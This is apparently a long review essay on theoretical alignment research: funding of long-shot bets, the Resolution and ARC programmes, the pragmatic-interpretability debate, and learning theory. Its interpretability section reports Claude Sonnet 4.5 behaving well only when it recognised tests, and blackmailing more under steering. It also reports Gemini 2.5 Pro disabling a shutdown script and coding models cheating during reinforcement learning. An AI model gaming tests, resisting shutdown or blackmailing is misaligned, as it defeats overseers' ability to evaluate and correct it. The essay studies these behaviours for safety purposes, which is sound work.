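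A single organisation can also make its bets more alike, because its researchers talk to the same colleagues and answer to the same chief scientist. Resolution plans to counter this by giving each research director substantial freedom over direction, culture and hiring. It also expects teams to benefit from working closely together, since one may notice an obstacle that another has missed. This could help a lot when bets are correlated, because teams that compare notes will find out sooner if an assumption they share is false.

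### Skewed returns and long delays in other fields

The history of invention gives some support to accepting many failures for a few large successes. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns, so they were worth, on average, between 8 and 120 times as much as the rest. The paper concludes that nobody should condemn a technology programme merely for its many economic failures, and that a programme often has to support a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success.

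They also concluded that the returns were so skewed that even a large portfolio would not have made the total predictable. Suppose, for example, that a funder backs 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 units and otherwise worth nothing. The portfolio returns 1,000 units on average, but there is a 37% chance that all 100 projects fail. If each project instead had a 50% chance of being worth 20 units, the average would be the same, but the total would almost never fall below 500. Alignment theory has far fewer than 100 programmes, so it could easily produce nothing even if the strategy is sound.

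These figures support hits-based funding less directly than they seem to. The data sets cover only inventions and innovations, so they leave out research that never led to one. They also measure economic returns, and an invention can still make money if it arrives ten years late, but an alignment method is useless if it arrives after an AI takeover. Most importantly, skewed returns in a field where some projects succeed don't show that another field will have any successes.

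Two American studies from the 1960s tried to trace where useful technology comes from, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Project Hindsight, which the Department of Defense ran from 1963, compared recent weapon systems with older ones that did similar jobs, to find the scientific and technical advances ("events") that had made the newer systems better or cheaper. It classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of all events, and only 0.3% came from undirected science.

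TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, followed five innovations back through their histories, in one case to the 1850s. They were the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. About 70% of the events it found came from "non-mission" research, meaning research without a practical goal. Most of this research was old by the time of the innovation:

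| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Each study's findings favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for, which is a reason to be wary of both. TRACES also seems to have chosen innovations that suited its conclusion, since all five had clear roots in science. But much of the disagreement may come from how far back the researchers looked. If undirected research typically happens 20 to 30 years before an innovation, a study concerned mainly with improvements over the previous 10 to 20 years will miss much of it. Hindsight also counted every event equally, although one of its few scientific events was the creation of the transistor. Given the skew that Scherer and Harhoff found, a count of events could be a very poor guide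 to their value.

Taken at face value, the TRACES figures are discouraging for alignment theorists, because about 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, and few people who worry about superintelligence expect to have that long. The Hindsight figures are more encouraging than the TRACES figures for theorists who start from a safety problem, as ARC does, but less encouraging for those who hope that general understanding will turn out to be useful.

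Deep learning's successes have come faster than either study would suggest. Yang and Hu worked out the scaling behind μP in 2020, and by 2022 it had helped tune a version of GPT-3. The toy model of superposition dates from 2022, and Anthropic's auditors were using sparse autoencoders on new models by 2025. Software needs no factory, and the same few companies can both do the research and use it. But these examples are the fast successes, and they leave out research that has yet to pay off, such as singular learning theory, which took about two decades to develop and has still not reached a deployed model.

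### Will the results come in time?

Resolution's founders think that artificial superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) collected the dates by which leaders of large AI companies said AI research would be fully automated, and these ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and added that they might not. Given these forecasts, the obvious objection to fundamental research is that it will come too late, since an explanation can come decades after the technology it explains, as thermodynamics did with the steam engine.

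A simple model shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a research programme has a 30% chance of eventually succeeding, and that the time to success, if it comes, follows an exponential distribution with a median of ten years. If only three years are available, the chance of success in time is about 5.6%, so most of the programme's expected value depends on having more time.

Christiano's first answer is that somebody should do the slow thinking now because nobody will have time for it later. If existing methods break down, he expects any delay to the most dangerous systems to last months or years, and he thinks a delay of even four years is less likely than not. People would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. He also expects early work to stay relevant. He thinks his 2016 prediction of what transformative AI would look like describes AI in 2026 well, and he expects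 the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

That would explain why ARC should start now, but it doesn't make ARC any faster. The theorists are counting on AI to speed up the work. Resolution's launch announcement gives two reasons to think that AI can now do some alignment research. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can run experiments. And in 2026 frontier models began to do serious mathematical research, and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Anyone who estimated the speed of alignment theory from how fast mathematicians worked in 2022 should revise the estimate.

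ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and in *Returning to ARC* Christiano advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools and make sure that ARC automates its work as fast as it can. Some of that work seems well suited to automation, because a computer can test whether a method for predicting a network's average output beats sampling with the same computation. It can score thousands of attempts this way without a person judging them.

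Resolution argues more generally that theory allows more automation than experiment alone. An AI system that produces research quickly will also produce mistakes quickly, so the difficulty is filtering them out. Theory and experiment provide two separate filters. Suppose that 10% of an AI system's proposed results are right, and that each filter passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. After one filter, a third of the surviving results are right. After both, 69% are. The second filter adds little if both make the same mistakes, for example because the proof and the experiment rely on the same confused definition.

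Resolution itself expects trouble with definitions. It suggests that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in June 2026 it judged that AI systems did not yet have the research taste of the best human researchers. Such judgments date quickly, and the gap may already be smaller. But the gap matters a great deal for a field that still lacks formal definitions of some of its main ideas, including "mechanistic". If AI did half of the work ten times faster and the other half no faster, the whole programme would go only about 1.8 times faster. In the model above, this would raise the chance of success within three years from 5.6% to about 9%. Tripling the speed of all the work would raise it to about 14%.

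AI can also speed up the development of more capable AI. If it tripled the pace of alignment theory but shortened the available time from three years to one, the chance would be back at 5.6%. Theorists gain only to the extent that AI helps them more than it helps AI developers, who have more money and computing power. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than attempts to raise an experimental score, which is a reason to hope AI will help theorists more. But AI developers also have plenty of ground truth, since they can measure a model's performance on most tasks they care about.

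A more awkward problem is that researchers would be relying on AI systems to help solve alignment before anyone had solved it. Resolution accepts that AI might become misaligned before it can do the necessary research, and isn't confident that automation will work in time even if the systems aren't scheming. Christiano warns that AI's conceptual work may remain "slop" that looks good in the short run. He also expects people to have trouble checking AI solutions quickly enough when the subject is unfamiliar. A machine-checked proof avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. People still have to decide whether the theorem describes a real network, which has always been the weak point of most theorems about neural networks.

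*Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* gives faster research with AI as one reason the team joined Resolution, but says it isn't clear how much this will help. The team had also worried that work on automating alignment research might improve AI's general capabilities. Their best guess is that Resolution will make good use of the abilities AI already has rather than improve them.

AI mathematicians weaken the objection that theory is too slow more than they weaken the objection that it is unlikely to work. A tenfold faster search will find a good explanation of a trained network sooner if one exists. Researchers will also learn sooner that a programme has gone wrong, which raises the value of bets as testable as ARC's.

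### Where the money and people go

Far fewer people work on these bets than on current models. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models' outputs at most laboratories. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in 2026 that Resolution was approaching 30 staff.

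Until recently, funders seemed to be moving away from theory. *Why I funded PIBBSS* observed that the main funders of technical AI safety had turned towards applied research, and hoped that individual donors would support more speculative work. It also admitted to not really knowing how to evaluate that work. This is a common difficulty with hits-based funding, which depends on telling promising long shots from hopeless ones.

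Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) shows how a funder committed to hits-based giving handled this in practice. The call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas. Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, the problem ARC works on, was among its favourites for researchers with a strong theoretical background. The call also invited theoretical work on inductive bias, including how likely training is to produce a model that schemes. But theorists had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy added that experiments were usually more sensible than mathematics for questions about today's language models.

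The funder was prepared to fail more than 90% of the time, but it still wanted some evidence that a project could succeed. It was most cautious about the projects least likely to work. It set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" because it thought the topic had not seen clear progress and its own staff might be unable to recognise a useful proposal. It was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would let it learn more before paying for a whole project.

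The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund. The institute's *Learning Theory* sets out the fund's aims for this field. It asks whether the local learning coefficient can predict when a model's honesty will change, how fast a model forgets its safety training during further fine-tuning, and whether some measurable statistic could reveal a goal that a model is hiding. It describes most current explanations of such failures as "post-hoc stories" that could not have predicted them. On the five-step scale, the fund is paying for researchers to get from step 1 to step 2.

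AI companies have endorsed this kind of research too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent teams should explore theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, and that the companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. This agrees with Resolution's complaint that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

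The largest commitment came in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that the new organisation launched in June as Sequent. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later. They had initially hoped to raise $100–150 million, and Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant of $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. A year earlier, the same funder had warned applicants off moonshots, so either its view of theory had changed or it trusted these founders more than its own ability to judge strangers.

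The supply of experienced researchers may now limit this work more than money does. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch, but it says that the whole field is short of such people and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to train early-career researchers, although it accepts that healthy sciences depend on them for new ideas. If it mostly hires theorists away from smaller groups, the number of approaches being tried might not grow, and could shrink.

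Resolution is guaranteed $108 million of the grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The announcement mentions no condition about research results. These terms suit work that may take years to produce results, but they leave the decision to abandon failing research mostly to the people running it.

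## Should researchers seek understanding first or start from a concrete problem?

Researchers need some way to notice when their own research programme is failing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that researchers should start from a concrete problem, or at least test any new insight on one within weeks. Critics replied that this rule would have prevented some of the most important discoveries in science. The dispute began over interpretability, but it matters at least as much for singular learning theory (SLT) and learning mechanics, which are further from practical use.

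### Why the team gave up full reverse engineering

Nanda's team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, so that people could read a model's algorithms much as programmers read source code. People might then be able to say for certain that a model was not deceiving its users. In 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of this plan was probably dead.

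Several obstacles remained. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed a network's activity with a significant error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off a component to see what it did, other components often compensated, which hid its role. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools over many steps, which left far more to explain. The team came to think that a network has some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nearly all the progress had been on the clear structure.

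The team had also lost faith in its measure of progress. In early 2024 it was improving the accuracy and sparsity of SAEs without knowing what better scores would make possible. It learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, and their poor results on some of these tasks contributed to the change of strategy.

### How proxy tasks work

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem nobody can study yet. The team calls the real problem a North Star. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the real problem.

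The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. However, the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the remedy, which used a single pair of prompts:

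v = activations on "you're in a test" − activations on "you are talking to a real user"

The researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations while it retook the tests. The model seemed less aware of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them.

The ultimate goal here is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available, since models before 2025 had shown little awareness of being tested. But Google DeepMind points out that if v also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour directly, though the team doubts that this happened. Even so, the 8% is better evidence that the 0% was misleading than of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

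In another proxy task, which resembles CoinRun, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Checking a prediction can also be enough to test understanding. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it answer harmful requests.

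Researchers could get good at the proxy and not at the real problem. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on the proxy and miss every strategic lie. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, which otherwise supports the change of strategy, describes this as the risk present throughout the plan. It has already happened to some extent in the hidden-goal task, where some of the winning solutions amounted to searching the training documents for suspicious text, which a real hidden goal might not leave.

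### Simple methods first

The team also tells researchers to try the easiest methods before inventing new ones. The easy methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and fitting a linear probe.

It followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They stopped there, without looking inside the model. The explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's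 coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

Complicated methods are still welcome if they do better than simple ones. The team says it would be delighted if SLT produced a method that verifiably worked. The reward-model experiment was roughly a test of this, and patterning did not clearly beat the alternatives.

### Limited room for curiosity

Researchers may still follow their curiosity under these rules, but they should start somewhere likely to matter, such as real cases of misbehaviour, and explore for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once and should then move on.

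One project compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the base model could also correct itself but didn't know when to. They thought of a test only after making this guess. They let the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

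The rules require an especially convincing North Star and proxy task for projects on toy models and tiny language models, whose quirks may not carry over to large ones. Most of the experimental work on SLT would face this higher standard, as would the toy model of superposition that led to SAEs. If the standard had ruled out that toy model, Nanda might not see it as much of a loss, since he thinks the field put too much effort into SAEs.

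The Sonnet example doesn't fit the rules very well either. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. Another project from his group spent a month or two without a clear goal. Google DeepMind, which reports all this, thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models. Google DeepMind's best example therefore supports checking a discovery against a task more than starting from one.

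### The case for understanding first

A commenter under the post objected to asking for a theory of change, meaning an account of how research will lead to a good outcome. The commenter wrote that for the most important breakthroughs, it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

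A commenter in an earlier forum debate made the same point about electricity, whose uses nobody could have described before knowing what it was, and about Galileo, who would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. An opponent replied that this argument would defend any research programme, including bad ones, so people still have to judge each programme on its merits. Asked what to look for instead, the commenter named deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. Nanda also wants feedback, so the two positions are closer than they first seem, but they differ over whether a researcher should also be able to name a use.

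David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability laboratory, tells Galileo's story in more detail in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles by 1600, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. The next year Galileo improved its magnification from three times to twenty and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators doubled his salary. Then, without a practical reason, he turned the telescope to the sky and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

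A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and changed the text. The story also partly supports Nanda. Practical people had developed the telescope, and Galileo needed only about a week in January 1610 to see that the moons moved with Jupiter, so he would have met a two-week deadline. But his discovery would have failed the other half of the test, because it didn't help with any practical problem people had.

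*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (yogesh, 2026) objects to how proxy tasks select research. It contrasts understanding a model with improving a chosen measure. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then compete on the chosen measure with people who don't. Research therefore survives if it beats simple methods, whether or not it improves understanding. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the written description, so the autoencoders explain little. They can also describe thoughts that are not there, which makes them risky for monitoring.

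Google DeepMind's stated standards avoid this problem. It asks people who propose a method to compare it with simple alternatives, but asks people who claim to understand something only for a successful, non-trivial prediction. In practice, yogesh may still be right, because funders and reviewers can read a benchmark score more easily than they can judge an insight.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after Google DeepMind's post. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better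 chance of knowing when it will stop working.

He also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones for now. In 2022, an explanation of one simple language task needed over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easy to read, and has not yet shown that the method works on existing ones.

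One critic of Gao's post thinks full understanding is impossible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, the critic sees no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic.

### Nanda's replies

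Google DeepMind responds to the criticism that it prefers quick wins to breakthroughs with "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. Their claim is about what the next researcher should do. They think curiosity-driven work is over-represented because so many researchers enjoy it most, but admit that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. Arb Research estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on pragmatic interpretability in 2025, which makes their claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

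The two-week limit is also less strict than it sounds. Researchers can treat it as a reminder to check their progress, and they can try a new approach to the same hard problem every two weeks. The team thinks it is easier to persevere with a great idea than to know which ideas are great. Asked whether it is giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse engineering but still aims to make advanced AI go well.

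These replies don't refute the argument from Newton and Darwin, but that argument is weak evidence of how often curiosity leads to useful results, because people remember Newton and forget the curious people who found nothing. Chris Potts gives more recent examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, such as the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This shows that understanding can have uses nobody planned, but this one made models more capable, as μP did. Another commenter under Google DeepMind's post observed that open-ended curiosity had driven most of the AI progress that people now worry about.

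### How to judge a theory with no applications

If a theory can't yet solve a practical problem, people need another way to judge it. In 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan argued about this in the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, using the sun as their example.

Vaintrob thinks a theory explains only tiny fractions of what people observe until it reaches a "critical mass". He imagined people before the Second World War who feared that the sun might destroy the earth. Physicists then had rough rules for how hot objects glow, an almost exact account of the hydrogen atom, and several limiting theories that each covered part of the truth. None of this explained the sun even approximately, but the same kinds of work led to a theory that did. Before that theory arrived, a critic might have said that physicists were on the wrong track. Vaintrob sees SAEs, infinitely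 wide networks and small solvable tasks as deep learning's counterparts to that early physics.

Chan replied that physicists in the 1930s knew much more about the sun than this suggests. The table sets out his comparison.

| Question about the sun | What scientists knew by the mid-1930s | Counterpart in deep learning theory in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is it made of? | Hydrogen and helium, from its spectrum | Almost none |
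| What powers it? | Hydrogen turning into helium, though not exactly how | Almost none |
| How do its measurable properties relate? | Patterns linking stars' mass, brightness and temperature | Scaling laws |
| What might it become? | A white dwarf or a neutron star | Infinite-width limits, perhaps |
| How long do such changes take? | At least hundreds of millions of years, from fossils and evolution | How well networks work in practice |

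The first two rows matter most to Chan because their counterpart would be an account of how training produces capable systems. Vaintrob conceded that he didn't know the history well and had mixed several periods together.

Chan thought Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, was a closer match for classical learning theory. Kelvin believed the sun shone because it was slowly shrinking under its own gravity. This could release about GM²/R of energy, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the sun's mass and radius, or about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules. At the sun's output of about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, that would last about 10¹⁵ seconds, or 30 million years. Kelvin's own estimate was about 20 million years, but biologists needed hundreds of millions for evolution.

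The missing energy came from nuclear fusion, which Kelvin didn't know about. Hydrogen loses about 0.7% of its mass when it fuses into helium. If a tenth of the sun's mass fuses, E = mc² gives 0.007 × 0.1 × Mc², or about 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules, which is enough to keep the sun shining for 10 billion years. Refining Kelvin's calculation could not have made up a factor of 300. Chan concluded that a Victorian who advised against more research like Kelvin's would have been basically right.

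He also considered the best case for Vaintrob's side. In 1935, more work on pure quantum theory might have looked useless for understanding the sun, though physicists later needed it to calculate how fast hydrogen fuses. But quantum theory had already explained much about stars by 1935, so its supporters could point to results.

Chan therefore argued that a theory that aims to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight that earlier learning theory lacked, as relativity did in physics. If it doesn't, people should be sceptical until it produces interesting experimental results. He thought SLT met this standard because it takes account of the many weight settings that give the same function, and he thought ARC's work met it too. Vaintrob replied that the insights Chan credited to SLT were much older and mostly unrelated to singularities.

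That reply exposes a weakness in the standard, since experts can disagree about whether an insight is new. Kelvin's contemporaries couldn't have named the insight he lacked either, but they could see that his figure contradicted the fossils. A persistent conflict with observation is therefore a more usable warning sign. Classical learning theory ran into such a conflict in the random-label experiment of 2016, whereas learning mechanics hasn't, and several of its predictions have come true. Learning mechanics looks more like the astronomy of stars' mass and brightness, which was sound but couldn't explain why stars shine.

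Chan now seems to give such work more credit. According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, when mathematically minded newcomers asked him what to study, he used to shrug and offer a few suggestions, including SLT. He now suggests mean-field theory and Tensor Programs first.

A reader of *Quick Paper Review*, Chan's earlier review of Simon and colleagues, suggested that even a theory's failures can be useful, because if sophisticated theories of training still can't explain large language models, the explanation probably lies in the data. Chan answered that the random-label experiment had already shown that data matter, and asked why a theory of data should do any better. He has a point about effort, since that experiment took far less work than a decade of theory.

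### Time, early signs and partial understanding

The two sides disagree less than one might expect about how long research should take to pay off. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years, and especially values those that come within two to five. A supporter of Gao thinks a line of work should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team says it would want frequent feedback even if advanced AI were twenty years away.

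They disagree more about whether early signs can be trusted. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and it takes six months to find out for certain. A patient researcher can try two ideas in a year, and has a 19% chance that at least one is good. Another researcher spends up to six months testing ideas for two weeks each, and pursues the first that looks promising. If half of the good ideas look promising after two weeks, and only a tenth of the bad ones do, her chance of ending up with a good idea is about 31%. But if good ideas look promising no more often than bad ones, her chance falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the better strategy does depend on how much can be learned in two weeks. That may be a lot for steering a chatbot, but a two-week trial of SLT near the start would have revealed very little about its use in alignment.

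The deepest disagreement is about the value of partial understanding. Nanda's team takes the Sonnet result to show that a crude understanding of a model can be enough to repair a broken test. A defender of this approach wrote under the post that such methods could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that they had worked. The commenter who cited Newton and Darwin wants research that would let people know in advance. On the five-step scale, the defender is describing a useful technique (step 4), while the other commenter wants a justified assurance (step 5). Partial understanding can clearly support a useful technique, but it is much less suited to justifying assurance, because whatever researchers have left unexplained could contain the behaviour they fear.

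Gao's supporter adds that pragmatic methods may stop working if developers rely on them too heavily. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may get an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses. Someone who understood the model could find the cause of the lying and fix it directly, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model.

Researchers who want full understanding can still accept Nanda's demand for feedback. ARC, for example, tries to estimate a small network's accuracy from its weights, which is a proxy task for understanding. Its failure on the network with 432 weights is the kind of clear result that Nanda's team lacked in early 2024. It is unclear whether success on networks that small would teach researchers much about large ones.

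## What must be achieved before theory yields usable alignment proposals?

To train a frontier model to behave as wanted, a developer must know which change in training produces that behaviour and have good grounds to expect it in untested situations. Even a complete explanation of a network with 432 weights would not provide this. There are at least five obstacles: the lack of a theory of natural data, the extra complications of reinforcement learning, the gap between average behaviour and rare failures, the lack of early warnings during training, and the difficulty of turning predictions into interventions.

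The learning-theory agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists concrete subproblems for each of these gaps. It separates established subproblems from questions on which UK AISI knew of no prior work. Established subproblems aren't necessarily close to being solved, and some in the middle column look as hard as those in the right column.

| Gap | Established subproblem | No known prior work |
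|---|---|---|
| Natural data | Which patterns in the data will a network reliably learn, and in what order? | Which behaviours appear only when two kinds of data are mixed? |
| Reinforcement learning | Can a model of training predict how sensitive the weights are to the data? | How does training move between stable states when the model changes its own data? |
| Rare failures | What can limit a system's actions in the few cases that a guarantee leaves out? | How much harm could an adversary of a given power cause? |
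| Early warning | Do two reward models start to disagree before reward hacking appears? | What could cheaply warn of sudden changes after pretraining? |
| Intervention | What is the least data one must remove to suppress a harmful ability? | How can one work back from a wanted behaviour to the data that would produce it? |

### Data that mean something

Theorists usually assume simple artificial data or describe real data by coarse statistics, but a model's values and goals depend on what its training data mean. For example, training models on insecure code led them to praise Nazis, even though the two kinds of text have hardly any words in common. To choose training data safely, a developer needs to know about such connections beforehand.

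Simon and colleagues list ten open directions that they expect a theory of training to resolve in the next decade. The second is a theory that can capture natural data. They suspect that networks learn mostly from a small set of statistics, and ask what those are and whether they change during training. They also admit that meaning is hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write a formula that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people needed deep learning to do it.

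A reader of Chan's review wanted more theory of data. The reader pointed out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions. Chan replied that the learner must matter too, because a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also think the field needs theories of both the data and the learner.

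The best partial result explains a scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how fast a language model's loss falls with more data from two properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as the model sees more of the preceding text, roughly as n^−γ. In a dataset of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. Setting n^−β equal to P^−½ shows that the longest useful context grows as P^(1/2β), so the avoidable part of the loss should fall as

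P^(−γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values were β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and cut the avoidable loss by about 35%. Transformers trained from scratch agreed with the prediction over most of the range tested, as did models trained on Wikipedia articles, where the predicted exponent was 0.141.

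This is a strong step 2 result because nothing in the formula was fitted to the learning curves. It also makes progress on another of Simon and colleagues' open directions, predicting scaling exponents in advance. But the researchers had to train models to measure γ, and the useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models can accept more than 100,000. The larger problem for alignment is that both exponents would probably stay about the same if someone rewrote every honest character in TinyStories as a liar.

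To help alignment, a theory of data would need to predict how a network will group tasks. For a training set of insecure programs, it should predict that malice is among the traits most likely to change, and that it is less likely to change if the same programs came from a security course. The theory should also cover mixtures of datasets, since a developer who tests two datasets separately may miss the effects of combining them.

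### Models that change their own data

Models learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, where the data depend on the model's own actions. A proposal that covered only fixed datasets would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous training.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory (SLT) to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with regret, G, which is how much less reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns on average than the best possible policy. Each training example is a whole episode. If an earlier version of the policy produced the episode, they reweighted it by how much more or less likely the policy being evaluated is to take the same actions.

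SLT's trade-off between accuracy and complexity then carries over, with regret in place of loss. To leading order, the learner switches from a simple policy to a more rewarding but more complex one after n episodes, where

n ÷ log n = Δλ ÷ ΔG

If the two policies differ by 100 in complexity, the switch comes after about 117,000 episodes when their average rewards differ by 0.01, and after about 248,000 when they differ by 0.005.

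Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Across 25 training runs, the mouse typically went through three stages:

| What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
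| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Between stages, regret fell suddenly and the estimate of λ rose, as the theory had predicted. If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have had the wrong goal, much as the CoinRun program did.

In this experiment, though, the rewards would have revealed the problem, because a mouse that heads for the corner often misses the cheese. The case is harder when the cheese is always in the corner during training. Then ΔG is zero, and the formula implies that further training will never make the learner switch. In earlier experiments with the same game, the mouse did learn to seek the corner.

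Like most of SLT's results, the theorem applies to a Bayesian learner, not SGD. It also assumes that no episode's reward can exceed what the best policy would expect from the same starting point, which excludes most tasks involving luck. Still, the paper is a start on UK AISI's question about how training moves between stable states when the model changes its own data.

Theory would succeed if it made a similar prediction for a language model. Suppose developers train a model on programming tasks, some of which it can pass by cheating. A useful theory would predict what share of the tasks must be exploitable for cheating to become the model's main strategy, and roughly when in training that would happen. Researchers could check the prediction by training models on task sets with different exploitable shares, and developers would learn how many tasks they had to fix.

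### From averages to rare failures

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. This is sensible for choosing a learning rate, but alignment also depends on rare failures. If an assistant answers a million questions a day and one answer in a million is harmful, it gives about one harmful answer a day.

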